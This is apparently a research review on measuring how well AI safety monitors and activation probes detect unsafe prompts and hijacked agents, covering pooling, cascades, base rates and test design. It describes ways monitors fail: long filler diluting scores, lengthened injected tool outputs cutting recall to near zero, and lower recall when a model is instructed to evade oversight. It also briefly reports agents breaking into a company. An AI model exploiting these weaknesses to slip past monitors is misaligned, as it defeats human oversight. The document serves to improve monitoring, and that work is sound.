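An attention probe can cope with long inputs if its training data includes them. Kramár and colleagues trained one this way, and it missed 1.34% of long attacks, compared with 87.88% for the original probe, and flagged 1.17% of harmless prompts. They probably measured the new probe's rates on slightly different prompts, because the percentages don't fit the same totals as their other results. But the improvement is clear, and it shows that the original probe failed because of its training, not because attention pooling can't work at this length.

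Monitors that read activations are hard to train on long inputs because there are so many activations to store and process. If a layer represented each token by 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, a prompt with 1,000 tokens would take up about 8 megabytes, and a prompt with 900,000 tokens would take up about 7.4 gigabytes. A thousand of the longer prompts would need 7.4 terabytes, and training has to go through them many times. Kramár and colleagues couldn't fit their full set of activations into their processors' memory, so they had to keep moving data in and out. Even with a data pipeline built for the purpose, training cost 22 times as much as on short inputs.

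A 22-fold increase matters most to researchers who train many probes. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and produced designs similar to MultiMax, though it had not been given any such designs. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. This result is weaker evidence that short training inputs are enough, because the search used some long inputs to choose which designs to keep.

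Training on long inputs could be worthwhile for an operator who has already chosen a probe design. That operator trains far fewer probes than someone comparing designs, and only has to train them once, while a weaker monitor would keep missing attacks for as long as it was in use. However, a rolling window gets most of the benefit without training on long inputs.

### When a maximum is the wrong choice

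McKenzie and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about pooling. In their tests, the best methods were attention, softmax (a weighted average like the one in the illustration) and the mean. Taking the maximum or the highest rolling average came close on one set of medical conversations but did worse overall, and using only the last token did poorly throughout.

One reason for the disagreement is that no input in their datasets was longer than 4,000 tokens, so there was less filler to dilute an average score. Another is that the monitors were looking for different things. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, which suits an average. A request for malware is harmful wherever it appears and can take up only a few tokens, so a maximum suits it better.

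There were signs of dilution even in these short inputs. McKenzie and colleagues found that a request for instructions on harassing people could score lower when the same message also asked for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. They didn't report how often this happened.

Later results also show no single best method. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared probes on texts of at most 512 tokens. Reading only the last token gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for taking the maximum across tokens and 0.853 for averaging all tokens. Averaging only the model's response tokens gave 0.932, so much of the shortfall from averaging all tokens came from including the rest of the text.

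*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested probes that detect invented facts in a model's answers. For one model, taking the maximum beat taking the mean by 8.1 points of ROC-AUC when answers were limited to 256 tokens, and by 12.1 points when the limit was 1,024. This fits the dilution account, since a false statement may be only a few words in an otherwise accurate answer. But these answers are very short compared with an agent's transcript, and invented facts may leave different traces than unsafe requests do.

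Smoothing the scores before looking for a peak is a compromise that Anthropic uses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, train probes on the average score over each run of 16 tokens, so that one token with a misleadingly high score is less likely to flag the whole exchange. They also changed how the training treats harmless text in harmful exchanges. The label applies to the whole exchange, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving a low score to a harmless introduction. Their method instead gives the loss at position t a weight of

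wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the smoothed score and τ controls how strongly the training concentrates on the highest scores. Harmless passages have low scores, so they contribute little, and a false peak in a harmless exchange receives a large penalty. Both changes reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using them together worked best. This weighting should become more important as inputs grow, because nearly all the tokens in a long harmful input can be harmless. The comparisons used exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, however, so they don't show how well it works beyond that.

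The probe in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* averages the eight highest scores among 16-token windows. This averaging, combined with a penalty for uneven scores in harmless text, raised recall by 35.55% relative to the earlier method at a 1% false positive rate. The test exchanges were about chemical and biological weapons and averaged around 3,000 tokens. On conversations of about 300 tokens, the improvement was much smaller, about one point or less on a related measure.

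These windows move forward one token at a time, so eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens. A single unsafe sentence can therefore fill them all, but all eight windows may also contain the same misleading word.

Whatever pooling method it uses, a probe can rank inputs well and still miss many high-stakes cases at the threshold set for raising an alarm. Gao retested activation probes on McKenzie and colleagues' benchmark, apparently on its medical records. The probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.945, but with a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate below 5%, it found only half of the high-stakes cases. The actual false positive rate was about 1%, and McKenzie and colleagues reported finding a similar share of cases, 43%, at that rate.

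In a test of agents that had read planted instructions, Gao's mean-pooled probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at the 5% setting. A probe that read only the last token had a lower ROC-AUC, 0.803, but caught two. The ROC-AUC figures compare single attempts, while each of the 38 cases combines up to ten attempts. This difference matters when deciding whether to count alarms per attempt or per case.

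### Cascades

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested applies two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, to the probe's score. It passes inputs that score at or below τ₁ and flags those that score at or above τ₂. It sends the rest to a prompted language model, whose classification is final.

In this invented example, there are 100 unsafe inputs and 10,000 safe ones:

| Probe's score | Unsafe inputs | Flagged | Safe inputs | Flagged |
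|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ or lower | 10 | 0 | 9,200 | 0 |
| Between τ₁ and τ₂ | 30 | 27 | 790 | 8 |
| τ₂ or higher | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |

The language model reads 820 of the 10,100 inputs, or about 8%. Recall is 87% and the false positive rate is 0.18%. Recall can't exceed 90% however good the language model is, because ten unsafe inputs never reach it.

Kramár and colleagues report that using a probe and consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 8% of cases gave a lower overall error than using either alone. They also describe a cascade that beats Flash at roughly 1/50 of its cost. These figures probably come from different settings, because if every input cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about 1/12 as much as sending them all. In an appendix, they put the share of cases sent to Flash at about 3%, which doesn't match either figure.

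The accuracy gain is less certain than the savings. The error ranges for most settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best settings using results on the test data. Choosing them this way tends to favour the cascade, though they don't consider it a problem because they varied only one quantity. The published error also combines all the test sets, so it doesn't show how much the language model helps with long inputs.

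Anthropic has tried a similar system on real traffic. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations alongside the existing service. It sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combined the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those the probe had passed on. A probe used this way can therefore raise many false alarms without inconveniencing many users. The whole system cost about one-fortieth as much as an earlier one that ran a classifier on everything, though part of the saving came from newer models and other improvements.

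Combining scores helps because the two monitors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that two classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than a probe's scores agreed with a classifier's. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging a probe's score with that of a weaker language model could outperform either alone. Adding the probe did not improve the peak performance of their strongest monitor, Llama-3.3-70B, but the cascade came close to that performance with a fraction of the compute.

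The rule for choosing which doubtful cases to send to a language model has to account for how common high-stakes inputs are. McKenzie and colleagues sent the inputs whose probe scores were closest to the median. That works in their test data, where half the conversations are high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between the two groups. In ordinary traffic, where almost everything is harmless, the median input is a typical harmless one. The language model would then check clearly harmless inputs, while suspicious ones would be judged by the probe alone. Choosing inputs by fixed score thresholds avoids this problem.

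A cascade whose thresholds work well on short inputs can work badly on long ones. With a mean-pooled probe, filler pushes harmful inputs below τ₁, so they never reach the language model. With a max-pooled probe, filler pushes harmless inputs above τ₁, and these long inputs take the most compute to check, since reading 100,000 tokens takes at least 100 times as much as reading 1,000. An operator who knows only what share of inputs reaches the language model could badly underestimate the compute needed. Checking a random sample of the inputs the probe lets through, as OpenAI does, would reveal some of the missed attacks, but if unsafe inputs are rare, the sample has to be large to contain any.

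## How should a monitor for rare unsafe content be tested?

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day and 10 of them are unsafe. A monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 8 of the 10 but also flag about 10,000 safe inputs. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need more than 100 working days to check one day's alarms. With a false positive rate of 0.001%, the monitor would raise only about 10 false alarms a day, and nearly half of all its alarms would be real.

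| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 8 | 10 | 44% |

A useful test has to distinguish between these rates, but many tests are too small to do so. The Wikipedia test has 1,600 safe inputs at each length, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.06%.

The rates in the table are for alarms that reach a person or interrupt a user. The first stage of a cascade can have a much higher false positive rate.

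### Why ROC-AUC hides the problem

Precision depends on the base rate π, the recall r and the false positive rate f:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When unsafe inputs are very rare, the ratio of true alarms to false ones is about πr/f, where π is the fraction of inputs that are unsafe, r is the monitor's recall, and f is its false positive rate. If 10 inputs in a million are unsafe and recall is 80%, the false positive rate has to fall to about 0.0008% before true alarms are as common as false ones.

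ROC-AUC doesn't depend on π, because adding more safe inputs of the same kind doesn't change how often an unsafe input scores higher than a safe one. ROC-AUC also gives almost no weight to the strict thresholds that matter here. False positive rates from 0 to 0.001% take up a hundred-thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis. One monitor could catch 80% of unsafe inputs in that range and another none, and their ROC-AUCs might still differ by less than 0.00001.

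The effect is large even when unsafe inputs are much more common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that read records of agents' tool calls for signs that planted instructions have taken control. One detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.879. At a threshold chosen on training data, it caught 77% of hijacked runs and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. If 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one. If 0.1% were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%.

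Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in test sets that contained both normal and anomalous samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

Tools that predict violence also lose precision when violence is rare. For a tool with a ROC-AUC of 0.70, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives a precision of about 70% when half the people are violent, 25% when a tenth are, and 10% when 3% are. The threshold is presumably stricter at lower base rates, since a single threshold with 70% precision in the first case would give about 21% and 7% in the others.

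Researchers don't need a test set with a realistic base rate to estimate precision. They can measure recall and the false positive rate on a balanced set, then put any base rate into the formula. Abbasi and colleagues also calculate an average precision for a stated base rate:

average precision = Σₖ (rₖ − rₖ₋₁) × precision at threshold k

Average precision is the sum of the precision at each threshold, from strictest to most lenient, weighted by the recall gained at that step. For the detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.879, average precision is 0.52 at a base rate of 10%, 0.23 at 2% and 0.16 at 1%. A detector that guessed at random would score close to the base rate.

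The formula gives a misleading answer if the harmless test inputs are unlike real ones. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of "hard negatives" (harmless runs that resemble attacks). At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives, so an operator needs to know what kind of harmless inputs a test used.

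### How many test cases are enough?

A monitor that makes no mistakes in a small test may still make many in use. If its true miss rate is m, it catches all of n independent unsafe inputs with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 50 inputs without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as m = 5.8%. For n inputs without a miss, m is roughly 3/n.

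The same reasoning gives the number of test cases needed to support a claim. Gao uses it to work out how many harmless cases an operator needs to set a threshold. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is at most p, the monitor has to handle at least

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

cases without an error.

| Highest error rate claimed | Cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
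| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

To support a claim of a 0.001% false positive rate, a monitor must process about 300,000 clean inputs with no false alarms. A monitor whose true rate was 0.001% would pass this test only 5% of the time, because it would raise three false alarms on average. Even a monitor with a tenth of that rate would fail about one time in four. If one false alarm occurs, the operator needs about 474,000 clean inputs in total to support the same claim.

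A small test can show that a monitor is bad, but it can't establish that the monitor's false alarm rate is very low. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* tested whether monitors could tell which of an agent's decisions a user should hear about. Each part of the test had 50 samples that called for an alert and 50 that didn't. When Kimi K3, an open model, read the raw records, it wrongly raised an alert on 22% to 40% of the samples that didn't call for one. Even the lowest figure, 11 errors in 50, is consistent with true rates from about 12% to 36%, all far too high for most uses. But if Kimi K3 had made no errors on those 50 samples, its true rate could still have been 6%, or 60,000 false alarms per million harmless inputs.

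Even several hundred harmless inputs are too few to show that a monitor's flags will usually be right when unsafe content is rare. In the tests by Abbasi and colleagues, a simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 76% of hijacked runs and flagged none of 825 harmless ones. That result is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 0.4%. If only 10 runs in a million were hijacked, as few as 0.2% of the runs it flagged could be hijacked ones.

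A test of long inputs needs many more cases, because a good overall result can hide failures at one length or position. Eight lengths and five positions make 40 combinations. Showing that the miss rate is at most 5% in each combination would take at least 2,360 unsafe inputs, even if the monitor missed none of them.

The cases also have to be independent. The Wikipedia test has 2,200 unsafe inputs at each length, but every needle appears with two kinds of filler, so there are at most 1,100 different needles. If a guardrail can't recognise a particular needle, it will probably miss both copies. Abbasi and colleagues handle a similar problem by grouping 2,686 recorded runs into 117 user tasks when they calculate the uncertainty of their results.

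Testing a monitor on 300,000 inputs of 100,000 tokens each takes 30 billion tokens, which is expensive for a research project, but a large operator may process that much anyway. Since nearly all real traffic is harmless, the share a monitor flags is a close upper estimate of its false positive rate, and nobody has to label the inputs it passes. Recall is much harder to measure on real traffic.

### What counts as one alarm?

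A false positive rate is hard to interpret without its unit, because monitors can classify tokens, steps or whole transcripts. Whichever unit a monitor uses, the burden of false alarms usually depends on how many transcripts a person has to open or how many tasks the system interrupts.

An operator can't tell from the false-alarm rate per step alone how many harmless transcripts a monitor will flag. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the steps in 1,000 harmless transcripts of 200 steps each, it raises 200 false alarms. These affect about 18% of the transcripts if they occur independently, but only 2% if they cluster with ten in each affected transcript.

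Recall changes with the unit too. Suppose a transcript has ten harmful steps and the monitor has a 30% chance of catching each one. If its errors are independent, it flags 97% of such transcripts, but the first flag may come after the agent has done most of the damage. Abbasi and colleagues score only finished runs, so, as they point out, their recall counts hijackings identified afterwards, not actions prevented. If a monitor is meant to stop an agent, its recall should be measured at the last moment when stopping would still help.

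The base rate also depends on whether it is measured per transcript or per step. If the 1,000 transcripts contain a single unsafe step in total, the base rate is one in 1,000 transcripts but one in 200,000 steps. Combining the per-transcript base rate with the per-step false positive rate would make the calculated precision much too high.

Gao argues that the false positive rate should be measured over whatever unit counts against the operator's limit on false alarms. In the test of agents that had read planted instructions, that unit was a case, which included up to ten attempts at the same task. If errors were independent, a 5% false positive rate per attempt would become 40% for a case with ten attempts, just as false alarms accumulate across chunks.

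Repeated attempts also make it harder to classify a case as safe or unsafe. Of the 82 cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, so 31 had both. In those cases, the monitor could raise a false alarm and also make a correct detection, and Gao counts such a case in both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. This method makes sense for a system that may retry a task ten times, but Gao warns that the results don't apply to a system that runs each task once or stops at the first alarm.

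### Planted needles and natural transcripts

Planting a needle lets researchers choose the length, position and needle share. Natural transcripts have realistic surroundings, but researchers can't choose what is in them and often can't be sure of the right answer.

| | Planted needles | Natural transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Known, if the filler is clean | Someone has to judge |
| Length, share and position | Chosen by the researcher | Tangled up with the task and the behaviour |
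| Unsafe cases | As many as the researcher can write | Often very few |
| Kinds of harm | Those that someone thought of | May include unexpected ones |
| Main risk | Clues left by the construction | Missed or mistaken labels |

The shortage of natural cases also makes monitors harder to develop. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes monitors that look for problems in tests of agents. The natural transcripts used for development contained few clear violations, so the developers changed tasks and prompts to produce more. They left these artificial cases out of the final evaluation. This division is sensible, but an evaluation on natural transcripts will give only a rough estimate of recall if violations are rare there too.

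Reviewing only the inputs a monitor flags measures its precision but not its recall, because reviewers never see the unsafe inputs it missed. Adding a random sample of unflagged inputs still leaves recall uncertain when unsafe content is rare. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged inputs and find nothing unsafe, up to 0.03% of unflagged inputs, or 300 in a million, could still be unsafe. If the monitor catches 8 unsafe inputs per million, its recall could be anything from under 3% to 100%.

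For rare harm, planted needles are therefore usually the only practical way to estimate recall, but they don't measure recall for kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company saw during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Its tests before deployment hadn't captured them. The company paused access, used the failures to build new tests, and added monitoring of whole trajectories. Turning real incidents into planted tests gradually fills some of the gaps, but only after the first incident of each kind.

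Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results come mainly from synthetic inputs and that future work needs data from real interactions. Their test is much better for showing that recall falls as inputs get longer than for predicting how much unsafe content a particular service would miss.

### Clues that planting leaves

A monitor can do well on planted cases by recognising how the researchers made them. Abbasi and colleagues found this in two sets of agents' records. In AgentDojo, which contains real models' responses to planted instructions, five fixed strings from the attacks appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that flags any run containing one of these strings has a ROC-AUC of 0.998. But the strings also appeared in 94.7% of the runs where the attack failed, so the rule mostly detects attempted attacks rather than hijacked agents.

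The other set, AgentDrift, consists of synthetic runs written by a language model. The string "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training runs but only 5% of hijacked ones. Removing all digits hardly changed the word-frequency classifier's performance, because many other words also distinguished harmless runs from hijacked ones. A test set can therefore still contain such clues after the most obvious one is deleted.

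Text length can also be a clue. In AgentDrift, the tool outputs in hijacked runs tended to be short. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each output that contained an attack, recall fell from 77% to 3% for the detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.879, and from 68% to zero for a small neural network that reads the sequence of tools. They didn't check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled an agent, but an attacker controls this text and could lengthen it. A correlation between length and the correct answer would be especially harmful in a test of long inputs, because it could be mistaken for an effect of length on the monitor.

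Testing on data from another source can reveal such shortcuts. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, where their ROC-AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.52. The word-frequency classifier scored 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.520 on AgentDojo. When Abbasi and colleagues trained it on some AgentDojo tasks and tested it on others, it scored 0.996, so AgentDojo wasn't simply too hard.

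AlignmentCheck, a prompted monitor released by Meta that hadn't been trained on either set, did transfer. It asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. It reads the user's request and the agent's actions but not the tool outputs, which contain the planted instructions. On AgentDojo it had a ROC-AUC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These scores may be slightly inflated because Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate the prompt.

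The monitor's alarms were less reliable than its ranking. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a base rate of 2%, its own decision rule would have a precision of 32% on AgentDojo but only 5% on AgentDrift. The model, prompt and base rate are the same, so the difference comes from the test data.

### A biased benchmark that two models approved

Asking a language model to check a benchmark may not reveal such clues. Xu wrote the first version of the test for leaked customer data by hand. For each of 40 kinds of data, it had one value that belonged to the customer and one that belonged to someone else. Two leading language models approved all 40 pairs, agreeing that the values were plausible and that nobody could tell from a single transcript whether a leak had occurred.

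Xu then compared the values in each pair. In 28 pairs, one could be called larger, later or of a higher tier, and in 25 of those it was the other customer's value. If each had been equally likely to be larger, a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, would have a probability of

2 × (3,276 + 378 + 28 + 1) / 2²⁸ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁵

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 25, 26, 27 or 28 out of 28. A monitor that treated large or late values as suspicious would therefore have done better than chance without using any information about whose data it was reading.

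To fix the test, Xu drew two values at random for each case and chose with equal odds which one belonged to the customer. Three earlier findings did not hold up. One model that had appeared to stay at 50% whatever help it received reached 79%. Reasoning had appeared to make monitors worse, but the fixed test showed the opposite. The average accuracy of monitors that had the correct value but no comparison rule fell from 90% to 68.2%, because they had partly relied on the size of the value.

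The sign test found a bias that Xu had thought to look for. Random assignment is more powerful because it also balances differences that nobody has noticed. In a test of long inputs, researchers can choose the filler and the position first, then create two versions, one with an unsafe needle and one with a harmless needle of about the same length and style. The monitor can't use the filler to tell the versions apart because it is identical in both.

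This doesn't remove clues from the needles themselves, such as AgentDojo's fixed strings. Varying the wording helps, as does testing a simple word-frequency classifier on the same inputs. Xu also used a program to check the longer transcripts, and it found two pieces of filler that happened to contain values used in the test. A person or a language model could easily miss these among dozens of turns.

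### What a test report should state

A single recall figure for a mixture of inputs says little about long ones. A report should give recall separately for each length, needle share and position, along with the number of cases. This invented extract shows some results for needles in the middle of the input, all at the same threshold:

| Input | Needle | Needle share | Unsafe inputs flagged | Harmless partners flagged | Unreadable answers, unsafe and harmless |
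|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 100 tokens | 5% | 188 of 200 | 3 of 200 | 0 and 0 |
| 50,000 tokens | 2,500 tokens | 5% | 172 of 200 | 5 of 200 | 12 and 10 |
| 50,000 tokens | 100 tokens | 0.2% | 104 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 14 and 11 |

When unsafe text stays at 5% of the input, recall falls from 94% to 86% as the input grows. When the input stays at 50,000 tokens, recall falls from 86% to 52% as the unsafe passage shrinks. Varying length and share separately distinguishes their effects better than adding filler to the same passage, which changes both at once. The separation is still imperfect, because a longer passage also gives the monitor more unsafe text to notice.

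The harmless partners show whether the monitor is responding to the needle or to the surrounding text. If it had flagged 100 of the 200 partners in the last row, its 52% recall would be little evidence that it detects the needle. Since the paired inputs differ only in the needle, researchers can also count the pairs in which the monitor flags the unsafe version and passes the harmless one.

Unreadable answers need their own column because studies count them differently. Chen and colleagues count them as errors, while AlignmentCheck flags them by default. In the last row of the invented table, treating unreadable answers as alarms would raise recall from 52% to 59% and the false positive rate from 2% to 7.5%. Refusals cause the same problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused 174 times when it ran AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, and leaving out the refusals would lower the false positive rate from 3.8%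 to 2.8%.

The researchers also have to fix the threshold before they see the test results. Otherwise they can choose whichever threshold happens to suit the test data, and the monitor will probably do worse on new inputs. The data for choosing the threshold should have different needles and tasks from the test data, not just different rows. In a dataset on refusals that Gao used, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. Removing them lowered recall at the 5% setting only from 72% to 71%, but nobody could have known that without checking.

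A threshold fixed in advance can still fail on new data. For the planted-instruction test, Gao chose thresholds on 100 separate cases, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 10%, but the main monitors had rates of 19% to 20% on the test cases. If the two sets of cases had been alike, the activation probe would have had less than a 0.2% chance of doing that badly, so the test cases must have differed in some way that affected the result. In another test, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for choosing a threshold, too few to support a limit of even 10%. The monitor raised no alarms because the procedure set no usable threshold, so counting this as a false positive rate of zero would have been misleading.

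Unfamiliar tools can have an even larger effect. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from the small neural network without changing its threshold, its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. An operator who adds new tools to an agent should therefore recheck the threshold on local traffic.

### What developers publish

AI developers often publish monitoring results as counts of flags or accounts of incidents, which are difficult to convert into detection rates. For example, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

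This is encouraging, but a flag count depends on the monitor as well as on the model. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 200 tasks and a monitor with 80% recall produces 160 true flags. That count would fall to 80 if the model misbehaved half as often, or if the monitor's recall fell to 40%. Lower recall is a concern here because, according to Forkast, a monitor that read only the chain of thought had much lower recall on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol when the model had instructions to evade oversight. That was an adversarial test, so it doesn't show that recall fell in the coding simulation. Planting the same known failures in both models' transcripts would help show whether the monitor's recall differs between them.

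OpenAI also states, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. Replaying a real incident is valuable because nobody invented the behaviour. But it is one case, chosen after the developers knew what had happened. By the formula for tests without a miss, one success in one independent case is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%.

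In a 9 September change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly says of its own results that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take limitations in monitoring into account.

An operator can't tell from any of these figures how recall changes with input length. The study of Gemini probes by Kramár and colleagues is more useful because it gives separate error rates for short and very long attacks. Its attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of very long ones. If one attack in a hundred were very long, the combined miss rate would be about 11%, and a reader who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that the probe misses most very long attacks.
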